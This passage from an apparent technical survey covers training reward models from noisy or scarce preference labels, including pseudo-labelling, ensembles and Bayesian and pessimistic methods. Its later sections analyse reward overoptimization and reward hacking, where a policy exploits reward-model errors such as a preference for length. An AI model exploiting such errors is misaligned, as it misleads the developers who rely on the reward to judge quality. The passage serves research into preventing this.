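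A designer can make repetition less wasteful. Keeping the vote counts, and giving a 3–0 vote more weight than a 2–1 vote, raises the value per label from 0.11 to 0.12. Asking a third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same majority with an average of 2.42 labels, which raises the value per label to 0.13. Comparing the same response with several different rivals, as in Aouad and colleagues' construction, averages out errors about that response while every label still covers a new pair.

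Labelling the same pair several times is worthwhile when new pairs are expensive. At ε = 0.3, majority votes become the better use of money once producing a pair costs about as much as labelling it. A robot trial or a rare medical case can easily cost more. The scaling law also implies that having fewer pairs may make little difference when there are many. Going from 300,000 pairs to 100,000 lowers √(log M) by less than 5%, so cleaner labels might compensate, although Aouad and colleagues did not test this.

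Some uses need individual labels to be right. A clean set or a test set, for example, is only useful if its labels are more accurate than the ones it checks. Repeated labels help with this and with estimating rater reliability, but they do not help where most raters make the same mistake. If 60% of raters choose the wrong response because it sounds confident, the majority vote of three raters is wrong about 65% of the time.

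Some examples can be given more labels than others. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) divides a fixed number of labels so that some examples get several, some get one and some get none. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates whether another label on an already labelled example would be more informative than a label on a new one. On images and tabular data, this method trained more accurate classifiers with far fewer labels than many other active learning methods. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of labelling objects in images, suggests repeated labels where the data are varied and annotators are inconsistent, and single labels where the images are similar and annotators agree. Neither *ActiveLab* nor the bounding box study used preference pairs.

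## Making up for missing labels with unlabelled data and earlier tasks

Human labels are scarce, but unlabelled behaviour is usually plentiful. Running a policy produces new clips, and a language model can write as many responses as a designer will pay for. This material, or labels from earlier tasks, can help identify the right reward function among the many that fit the human labels. But nobody has judged the new behaviour, so each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels, and a false assumption can make the reward model worse.

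### Confident predictions as labels

A *pseudo-label* is a reward model's own prediction, used in training as if it were a human label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used pseudo-labels to train simulated robots. Like RIME, it builds on PEBBLE. It draws random pairs of clips from the policy's past recordings, and the reward model predicts the winner of each pair. If the predicted probability is above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, SURF adds the pair to the training data with the predicted winner as its label.

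On its own, such a label changes the reward model very little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's weight in the gradient is one minus the probability that the reward model already assigns to it. This weight is at most 0.01 here, compared with 0.5 for a human label on a pair where the reward model rates both options as equally likely to be preferred.

SURF makes the pseudo-labels more useful by cropping the clips. It cuts both clips in a pair from 60 steps to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, with a separate starting point for each, and keeps the label. The reward model may be less sure about the cropped pair, in which case training on the label changes the model more. SURF also crops the clips that people have labelled, so one human label yields many slightly different examples. This assumes that removing a few steps doesn't change which clip is preferred. That is reasonable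 for walking, but if a robot arm drops a cup at the end of a clip, cropping may remove the reason for the label.

With 400 comparisons, SURF matched a policy trained on the true reward in Window Open, a task for a simulated robot arm, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. On a walking robot with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and they worked best together. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance. In all these tests, a program supplied error-free labels based on the true reward, so the results don't show how well pseudo-labels work when the original labels contain errors.

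### How an early mistake grows

Suppose a reward model's only input is which of two answers is longer, and length has nothing to do with quality. By chance, the longer answer won in nine of the designer's ten human-labelled pairs, so the model gives the longer answer a 0.9 probability of winning. This exceeds the confidence threshold of 0.8, so the model labels the longer answer as the winner in all 1,000 unlabelled pairs. About 500 of these labels are wrong. After retraining on all 1,010 labels, the model gives the longer answer a 0.999 probability of winning.

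Another 100 human labels would have corrected the original model. If they had split evenly between longer and shorter answers, the longer answer would have won 59 of 110 comparisons, or 54%. With the 1,000 pseudo-labels still in the data, it would have won 1,059 of 1,110, or 95%.

A confidence threshold protects the reward model only as far as the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. In this case, a threshold of 0.95 would have excluded the pseudo-labels. But if the longer answer had won all ten human comparisons, nothing in the data would have limited the model's confidence, which could then have passed any threshold.

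### Self-training for language reward models

Self-training repeats the cycle of pseudo-labelling and retraining. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, using about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets with most of the labels hidden. They kept pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 and ran three rounds. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

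| Starting model | Human labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap for Gemma-2B and nearly nine tenths for Llama3-8B. Each round also trained on the human labels again, so longer training may explain some of the gain. He and colleagues also started from PairRM, a small model that other developers had already trained to judge responses. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1% without any new human labels.

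The improvement did not extend to every kind of question. In the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, the preferred answers tend to be shorter. Gemma-2B scored 50% on this section before any preference training, 36% after training on a quarter of the human labels, and still 36% after self-training. Training on all the human labels gave 37.5%. The model had apparently learned from the human labels to prefer long answers, and its own pseudo-labels could not correct this.

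He and colleagues then used the Gemma reward models to label data for training a policy with DPO. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, the policy scored 1.76 with the reward model from before self-training and 2.29 with the one from after. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained on too few human labels may produce poor pseudo-labels, whose errors then spread through later rounds.

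### Pseudo-labels for single responses

Many useful responses have no alternative to compare them with, as in question-and-answer datasets, which usually contain one answer per question. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use such responses to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, SSPO, takes the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward of a response. It uses human-labelled pairs to estimate how the rewards of winners and losers are distributed, then finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. SSPO labels an unpaired response a winner if its reward is above the threshold and a loser otherwise. Training begins with the human labels and gradually shifts weight to these pseudo-labels.

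Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate every winner from every loser, but only if the two groups are far apart. If both groups' rewards are normally distributed with the same spread, the theorem requires their averages to be about nine standard deviations apart for 611 pairs and a 95% guarantee. They call the theorem a conceptual foundation. In their experiments, the two groups overlap considerably early in training.

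With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, SSPO gave Mistral-7B a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a judge model compares responses and the score adjusts for their length. DPO reached 17.0% with the same pairs and 18.0% with ten times as many. SSPO's advantage was less consistent for Llama3-8B. With 611 pairs, it scored 14.8%, about the same as the 14.9% for He and colleagues' self-training. With 6,113 pairs, it reached 20.7%, while the best alternative reached 16.7%.

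These gains may not come from preferences that SSPO recovered. When asked how to sew on a button, the trained policy gave a step-by-step guide much like one in the unpaired data, so it may partly have been imitating well-written answers. A toy experiment, in which the task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, also raises doubts. In one condition, Lee and colleagues reversed half of the labels, which left no information in them. SSPO still chose correctly 75.7% of the time with ten labelled pairs and 56.3% with 100, so the correct choices must have had some other source, such as the unpaired examples or the starting model's tendencies.

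Using a threshold to judge single responses also requires rewards that are comparable across prompts. Bradley–Terry training does not provide them, because it fits only the differences within pairs. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would mark both responses to the first prompt good and both to the second bad.

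PerSPL, published in October 2026, learns a separate reward for each user. To make scores comparable, it penalises the square of each labelled pair's average score, which pulls the scores of both pairs in the example toward 0.5 and −0.5. For each user, it then estimates how the chance that a response was preferred rises with its score. It pseudo-labels the responses for which this chance is high or low enough and skips the rest.

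The penalty determined whether pseudo-labels helped or hurt accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested four settings on two datasets, with pools of 50,000 and about 150,000 unlabelled responses. Without the penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users whose labels were part of the main training. With it, they raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new users, the gain was at most 0.6 points. The gains may be small partly because the penalty pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones toward the same average, so the better of two poor answers counts as good.

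The unlabelled responses also have to resemble the labelled ones. In another test, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, and training on the labelled pairs alone gave 81.5% accuracy. Pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the same language models generated the labelled and unlabelled responses, but only 0.7 points when other models generated all the unlabelled ones.

### Unlabelled behaviour as a mixture of good and bad

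Sometimes a designer has labels of only one kind, such as a few demonstrations of success, and many unlabelled recordings. A common shortcut is to treat all the unlabelled behaviour as bad. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this by training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behaviour and using the classifier's output as the reward.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that the shortcut fails as the policy improves, because more of its behaviour becomes good. If training weights demonstrations and policy clips equally, the best prediction for a good clip is 1/(1 + η), where η is the share of policy clips that are good. This prediction falls from 0.91 when 10% of policy clips are good to 0.53 when 90% are. A flexible classifier can reduce its loss further by using irrelevant differences, such as lighting, to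 tell demonstrations from policy clips, and will then give successful behaviour a low reward.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the unlabelled clips as a mixture. Let G₁ be the average loss from calling the known good clips good, G₀ the average loss from calling them bad, and U₀ the average loss from calling the unlabelled clips bad. Since a share η of the unlabelled clips is good,

U₀ = η G₀ + (1 − η) × (average loss from calling bad clips bad).

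The last term is the part of the training loss that would normally require labelled bad clips. Solving for it and adding the loss on good clips gives the positive-unlabelled risk:

risk = η G₁ + U₀ − η G₀.

Suppose 40% of the unlabelled clips are good, and the reward model gives each good clip a 0.9 probability of being good and each bad clip 0.2. Then G₁ is 0.105, G₀ is 2.303 and U₀ is 1.055. The risk is 0.042 + 1.055 − 0.921 = 0.176, the same as with full labels.

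Like the backward correction, this formula subtracts a loss, so a large network can lower the total by making that loss large. If the network memorises the demonstrations and gives them a probability of 0.999999, G₀ rises to 13.8 and U₀ − η G₀ falls to −4.5, although the network has learned nothing about the other clips. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops this difference from falling below zero, or below a small negative limit.

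The designer also has to supply η. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the same risk to recorded robot behaviour, sets it to 0.5 throughout. If half of the clips are good but the designer assumes 30%, the prediction for good clips settles at 0.6 when it should be 1. If the designer assumes 70%, the uncorrected risk has no lower limit. The known good clips must also be typical of good behaviour. If every demonstration opens a drawer by its left handle, the formula will treat opening it by the right handle as a failure.

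Xu and Denil also apply the method to a small set of recordings in which people have assigned numerical rewards to individual states. A reward model trained on these states may overrate unfamiliar ones, so a second network learns to recognise where the reward model is reliable. It uses the annotated states as positive examples and the policy's own states as the unlabelled mixture. The method sets the reward to zero wherever this network outputs 0.5 or less. Xu and Denil argue that the reward model is reliable on the annotated states because its training error is low, but a model that has memorised a wrong label also has a low training error.

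### Learning from earlier tasks

A robot's unlabelled recordings can show how its actions change the world, even if they don't show which changes people want. Yang and colleagues use such recordings to learn features of each state that help predict where the robot will go next. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the preference labels only have to determine a few hundred weights. While the features stay fixed, the search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

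In simulated tests with 2,000 comparisons from a program, this approach averaged 663 on four tasks for a four-legged robot and 533 on four tasks for a two-legged one. The best competing methods scored 631 and 254. Using the comparisons to adjust the features as well raised the scores to 847 and 763. In a related test on the four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%.

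The recordings must cover the behaviour that the task needs. When the task was to move a point to the bottom-right corner of a square, the full method scored 6, compared with 598 to 927 for the other three corners. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to how few recordings reached that corner.

Labels from earlier tasks can help more directly. *Meta-learning* uses them to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly. For each of many earlier tasks, it takes a few gradient steps on some of the labels, measures the updated model's error on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error. When the labels are personal preferences, each user is a task.

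The PerSPL experiments included a meta-learned reward model called MRM. They also included LoRe, which uses earlier users to learn a small set of reward functions and then fits only a mixture of them to each new user. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices. The Skywork column gives results for a public reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, used without further training.

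| Dataset | Labels per new user | Skywork | One reward model for all users | MRM | LoRe | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 9 | 82.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 10 | 67.4% | 63.2% | 70.9% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.6% | 64.3% | 69.8% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12 | 76.9% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

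MRM beat the shared reward model by 3.0 to 7.7 points on three datasets but fell slightly behind it on Chatbot Arena. That dataset had 19 earlier users with only 25 labels each, compared with 20 users and 100 labels each in the Reddit dataset. In LoRe and PerSPL, as in MRM, a new user's labels determine only how to mix two to five reward functions. Ten labels can be enough for this if the new user's tastes are close to some mixture of earlier users' tastes. A user who wants something no earlier user wanted would need a reward function outside the set.

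MRM, LoRe and PerSPL all use the Skywork model's internal features, and much of their accuracy in the table was already present in that model. Results from He and colleagues also show how much the starting model matters. Before self-training, Llama3-8B, with a quarter as many labels, was 16 points more accurate than Gemma-2B. However, a pretrained model's old preferences carry over along with its knowledge, and a few new labels may not be enough to change them.

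### Labels from an AI judge

An AI judge removes the shortage of labels but introduces its own errors. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both the accuracy of a judge's labels and the success of the resulting policy in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*. They gave Gemini, a model that accepts images and text, a short description of a robot task and three frames from each of two clips. Gemini described and compared the clips, then chose the better one or called a tie. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours.

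Luu and colleagues discarded the ties and trained a policy on the remaining labels, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained one policy on labels from the programmed reward and another to imitate the recordings, about half of which showed success.

| Task | Accuracy of Gemini's labels | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with programmed labels | Success from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
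| Drawer Open | 70.0% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Sweep Into | 69.4% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| Plate Slide | 80.7% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 39.1% |
| Door Open | 70.0% | 70.9% | 85.0% | 57.5% |

Even with 20% to 30% of the labels wrong, the policies had success rates 13 to 23 percentage points higher than imitation did. If the errors were random, 10,000 labels with 70% accuracy would be equivalent to about 1,600 clean ones by the earlier measure.

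Label accuracy alone did not predict how much the errors hurt performance. Gemini's labels were about 70% accurate on three of the tasks, but performance was lower than with programmed labels by 2 points on Drawer Open, 14 on Door Open and 19 on Sweep Into. Some tasks may be more sensitive to random errors, or Gemini may have made consistent mistakes, for instance because three frames did not show whether the object had gone into the hole. The comparison slightly favours Gemini's labels, because Luu and colleagues chose the strength of dropout, a training setting, separately for each task according to the success rate.

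Luu and colleagues also combined AI labels with a pretrained vision model on a physical robot arm. The vision model reduced each camera image to 512 numbers, and Gemini labelled 1,000 pairs of clips taken from 100 recorded attempts. The resulting policy succeeded more often than policies from three other methods at picking up a banana and opening a drawer, but each test had only ten trials.

### Pairs from a model's own samples

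A policy can also write responses and judge them itself. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, one such method, Spread Preference Annotation, raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.1 to 1.5 points over DPO on the same human labels. The gain is modest, perhaps because the policy's own judgments add no outside information about what people want.

Another way to make synthetic pairs is to draw many responses to one prompt, score them with the reward model, and label the highest-scoring one as better than the lowest-scoring one. The large gap between their scores makes the label more reliable. Suppose the true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Of two random responses, the one with the higher score is truly better 75% of the time. With 16 responses, the highest-scoring one is truly better than the lowest-scoring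 one about 99% of the time.

A policy trained on these accurate labels can still learn the reward model's errors. In the same example, the scores of the best and worst responses differ by 5.0 on average, but their true rewards differ by only 2.5. The reward model's errors make up the other half of the gap. If the model overrates length, the winning response will usually be both better and longer, and the policy will learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. Drawing more samples makes the labels even more accurate, but errors still make up half of the gap.

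## Acting cautiously on an uncertain reward model

Correcting labels, filtering them and adding unlabelled data all leave some errors in the reward model. Errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it do little harm on average when responses are drawn at random, but policy training selects for responses whose scores are too high. Cautious methods therefore reduce the reward the policy gets for a high score when that score is uncertain.

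### How a search finds the overrated responses

Suppose all of a language model's responses to a prompt are equally good, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model's scores differ from 0 by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, a single response scores 0, the highest-scoring of 8 responses scores 1.4, the highest of 100 scores 2.5, and the highest of 10,000 scores 3.9. The chosen response's true reward is still 0, so the entire apparent gain is error.

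When responses differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, a response that scores s above the average has a true reward that exceeds the average by

s × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

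With equal variances, half of the gain in score is a gain in true reward. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so random error makes further searching less effective but never harmful.

Rare, large errors can make it harmful. Suppose the scores are exact for all but one response in 1,000, which contains a phrase that earns a score of 10 although its true reward is −1. The true rewards of the other responses have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system returns the highest-scoring response:

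| Responses drawn | Chance that at least one contains the phrase | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

An audit of 100 random responses would miss the phrase nine times out of ten.

### Overoptimization

This rise and fall in the true reward is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with GPT-3 models. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward, as Aouad and colleagues did in later tests. Their large model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth of these for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against the smaller models by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while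 the learned reward kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

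The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because they always favored the response that the large model scored higher, so overoptimization can occur without wrong labels. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

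The simplest precaution is to limit divergence from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues' scaling law implies that this limit should grow with log M. The right limit also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement. They also found that a KL penalty did not raise the true reward at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

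Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of policies trained directly on preferences, as in DPO. A correction for response length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

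### Ensembles

A divergence limit treats all unfamiliar responses alike. An *ensemble*, a group of separately trained reward models, can help identify which ones have unreliable scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

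| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| B | 2.0, 2.5, 2.5, 3.0, 7.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| C | 2.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.68 |

One reward model probably scores B too high. The mean still ranks B above A, while the minimum and the variance penalty rank A above B. Response C is probably excellent, with one model scoring it too low. The minimum ranks C below A because a single low score is enough to reject a response, but the variance penalty still ranks C first.

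One weakness of the variance penalty is that it depends on the scale of the rewards. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples. With λ still at 0.5, A then gets 5.96 and C gets 5.92, so the choice changes even though the responses are the same. Flipped labels shrink the fitted reward differences, so a λ chosen on clean labels may be too small for noisy ones. The ensemble members' scores also need a common zero point, because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores. Gao and colleagues, for instance, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was 0.

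Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels. These models differed only in the initial values of the reward output and the order of the training examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main tests had 44 million each.

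In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final true reward over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with some labels flipped. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum reward, or penalizing variance across its members, prevented overoptimization with both kinds of labels. Scoring by the mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped, because one member's large overestimate can raise a response's average enough for it to be selected.

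Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training the policy with PPO. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it lost much of the possible gain. Ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues used larger reward models, including ones with 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy.

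These tests favour ensembles in one respect. The flips were random, so they gave the members no consistent false pattern to learn.

### Errors that all the members share

Averaging an ensemble's scores reduces only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose the true reward and each member's error each have a variance of 1. With one reward model, half of the gain in score is a gain in true reward. With five members whose errors are independent, the error variance of their mean is 0.2 and that share rises to 83%. If the members share half of their error variance, the share is only 63%, and adding more members cannot raise it above 67%.

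The minimum and the variance penalty cannot detect shared errors either. If all five models overrate long answers by 2 points, a long answer's mean and minimum both rise by 2, and its variance stays the same.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that share a pretrained language model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Members usually share a pretrained model and differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the final training stage. Both types of ensemble outperformed a single reward model, in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses, but those with separate pretraining generalised better. A likely reason is that models from one pretraining run represent text in the same way and so tend to make the same mistakes.

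Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a policy optimized against one reward model did not necessarily improve according to another trained on the same data. An ensemble can use this kind of disagreement. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate several kinds of reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

Pretraining several language models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less. In one, the ensemble members share a single network but have separate linear outputs. In another, each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed model. In a comparison, this was more effective against reward hacking than separate linear outputs. A third design averages the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it produces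 only one score per response, so disagreement can no longer be measured.

### What a Bayesian posterior expresses

A few trained models are a rough sample of the reward functions that could explain the labels. A Bayesian reward model assigns a probability to each of these functions. It starts from a *prior*, the probabilities before any labels arrive, and multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability that the function would have produced the observed labels. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*.

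Suppose the reward difference between A and B can be only −1.4, 0 or 1.4, and all three are equally likely at first. If the difference is 1.4, a rater chooses A 80% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Labels | Difference is −1.4 | Difference is 0 | Difference is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 for A | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 8 for A, 2 for B | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |
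| 80 for A, 20 for B | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

The last row shows the two kinds of uncertainty that expected information gain distinguishes. The 100 labels have removed almost all uncertainty about the reward function (*epistemic uncertainty*), but they have not reduced the variation in the labels themselves (*aleatoric uncertainty*), so the next rater still has a one in five chance of choosing B.

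Caution helps with epistemic uncertainty, because a score based on few labels may be far too high. But if a thousand raters have split evenly on a pair of responses, the fitted difference between their scores is reliably close to zero, and lowering both scores because raters disagree would only teach the policy to avoid subjects on which people differ.

The posterior can also discount a high score without a separate penalty. If true rewards have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and two responses both score 3 with error variances of 0.25 and 4, the formula given earlier gives expected true rewards of 2.4 and 0.6. When a policy picks the response with the highest posterior average, the true reward will on average equal that posterior average, however many responses the policy searches, provided the prior and the error variances are right. But nobody knows the right prior for a large language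 model, and exact posteriors require too much computation.

### A non-negative Bayesian reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, approximate a posterior at little extra cost. An ordinary reward model multiplies a language model's internal features by a list of weights, any of which may be negative, and adds up the results. Their model, BNRM, computes

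reward = Σ θₖΦₖ,

where θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in the response and Φₖ is that factor's weight across all responses. Neither can be negative. Both are random quantities, so the model has a distribution over rewards. The distribution of θ represents ambiguity in the preferences, and the distribution of Φ represents uncertainty about which factors matter.

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for moving these distributions away from a prior that favours small values. The penalty is meant to leave only a few factors active, so that incidental features of a response have less influence on its reward. Duan and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.00001 because that gave the best average accuracy in their tests, whereas Bayes' rule would give the part of the penalty that concerns each response a weight of 1. The model's spread is therefore closer to tuned regularisation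 than to a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

They flipped 25% of 40,000 preference labels at random and trained reward models from two small language models. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source and on RewardBench. GRM is an earlier method that also keeps training the reward model to generate text.

| Method | Gemma-2B, same source | Gemma-2B, RewardBench | Gemma-2-2B, RewardBench |
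|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 61.1% | 67.5% |
| Label smoothing | 65.7% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| GRM | 71.1% | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| BNRM | 71.8% | 67.6% | 80.6% |

BNRM beat ordinary training by 6 to 13 points but beat GRM by only 1 to 3. With ten times as many labels, GRM scored slightly higher than BNRM on same-source pairs for Gemma-2B (75.3% against 74.4%). Duan and colleagues trained BNRM at five times the learning rate they used for the baselines, which may explain its faster early progress and part of its lead.

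With Gemma-2B and 40,000 labels without added label flips, BNRM reached 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 65.2% for an ensemble that averaged three ordinary reward models and 64.5% for ordinary training. BNRM also takes less compute than an ensemble, adding 8% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model and 1% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one.

These figures all measure the reward model's accuracy, but an accurate reward model can still have a few extreme errors for a policy to exploit. Duan and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling from up to 405 responses per prompt, again without added flips. They used another reward model's scores as the true reward. Of the methods compared for Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary reward model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but those responses had the lowest true reward. The responses BNRM chose had the highest true reward.

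The evidence from a trained policy is less direct. Duan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO on BNRM's rewards and tested it on eight benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 39 points on TriviaQA and 17 on a reading test, while changes on the other six ranged from −3 to +5 points. Two experts judged 50 pairs of responses and on average preferred the trained policy's response in 51% and the starting model's in 31%. Neither expert compared the trained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model, so their judgments show that the training helped but can't show whether the Bayesian part of BNRM contributed.

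### A belief about the stage of a task

The uncertainty may concern how much of a task a robot has completed. A *reward machine* describes a task as a series of stages, such as fetching coffee and then reaching the office, and rewards the agent for finishing. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) extend their 2024 method for learning such machines when the event sensors make mistakes. In their example, 2 of 108 squares on a map have a coffee machine. When a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports coffee, the probability that the agent has really found it is only 65%, because coffee is so rare. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each stage it might have reached, uses these probabilities to choose actions, and gets its reward according to how much the probability that the task is finished has risen. The 2024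 version worked only with discrete states, but the new one also handles continuous motion. At a sensor confidence of 80%, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order but mostly failed with five. The method also assumes that the agent learns without error whether it has finished the task.

### Pessimistic estimation

Under *pessimism*, the designer scores each policy by the lowest value it gets from any reward function that fits the labels reasonably well, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Taking the minimum of an ensemble is a rough version of this that uses a handful of trained models in place of the full set of functions.

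According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit converges to the true reward when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also proved that a policy trained on that fit can still fail where one trained on a pessimistic fit succeeds, provided the data meet a coverage condition. Such conditions generally require the labels to be informative about the behaviour of a good policy, but not about every possible behaviour.

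A reward model can be accurate where it has many labels and still mislead the policy. Suppose one style of answer has a true reward of 1 and enough labels that its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Another 100 styles have a true reward of 0 and only a few labels each, so their estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest of those 100 estimates is 2.5 on average, so a policy that maximizes the plain fit almost always picks a style with a true reward of 0.

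A pessimistic policy might subtract two standard errors from each estimate. The good style then scores about 0.8. One of the others still beats it if its original estimate is above 2.8, which happens in about 23% of datasets. Subtracting three standard errors reduces that share to about 1%. The margin has to grow with the number of options the policy can search, and a language model can produce an enormous number of responses.

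The example also shows why coverage matters. If the good style were one of the 100 with few labels, pessimism would lower its estimated reward as much as the others', and the policy would be unlikely to find it.

### What caution costs when the model was right

Subtracting the same amount from every response's estimated reward doesn't change which finished response a system chooses. Caution can lead to a worse choice when it lowers some estimates more than others and the lowered estimates were correct. Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unusual one has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of two standard deviations reduces the estimates to 0.8 and 0, so the system returns the familiar response. If the original estimates were right, it gets 1.0 less reward than it would have without the penalty.

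The expected loss is 1.0 even if the estimates are only right on average, but the system avoids a 16% chance that the unusual response is worse. That may be worthwhile for medical advice, where one bad answer can do great harm, but not for suggesting story titles.

Coste and colleagues saw little of this drawback in their tests. The minimum and the variance penalty matched or beat the average single reward model at every strength of KL penalty they tried. But the policies trained on single models were overoptimizing, so there was an error for caution to prevent. The strong KL penalty on a single model, which lowered the true reward considerably, better shows what happens when a precaution also holds back useful changes.

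Caution can also keep the reward model uncertain. If raters label only what the current policy writes, and the policy avoids unusual responses, those responses are never labeled and their high scores are never checked. A designer can limit this by having people label some of the responses whose scores the penalty lowers most, even though the policy would not have chosen them.

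## Correcting random reward errors during policy training

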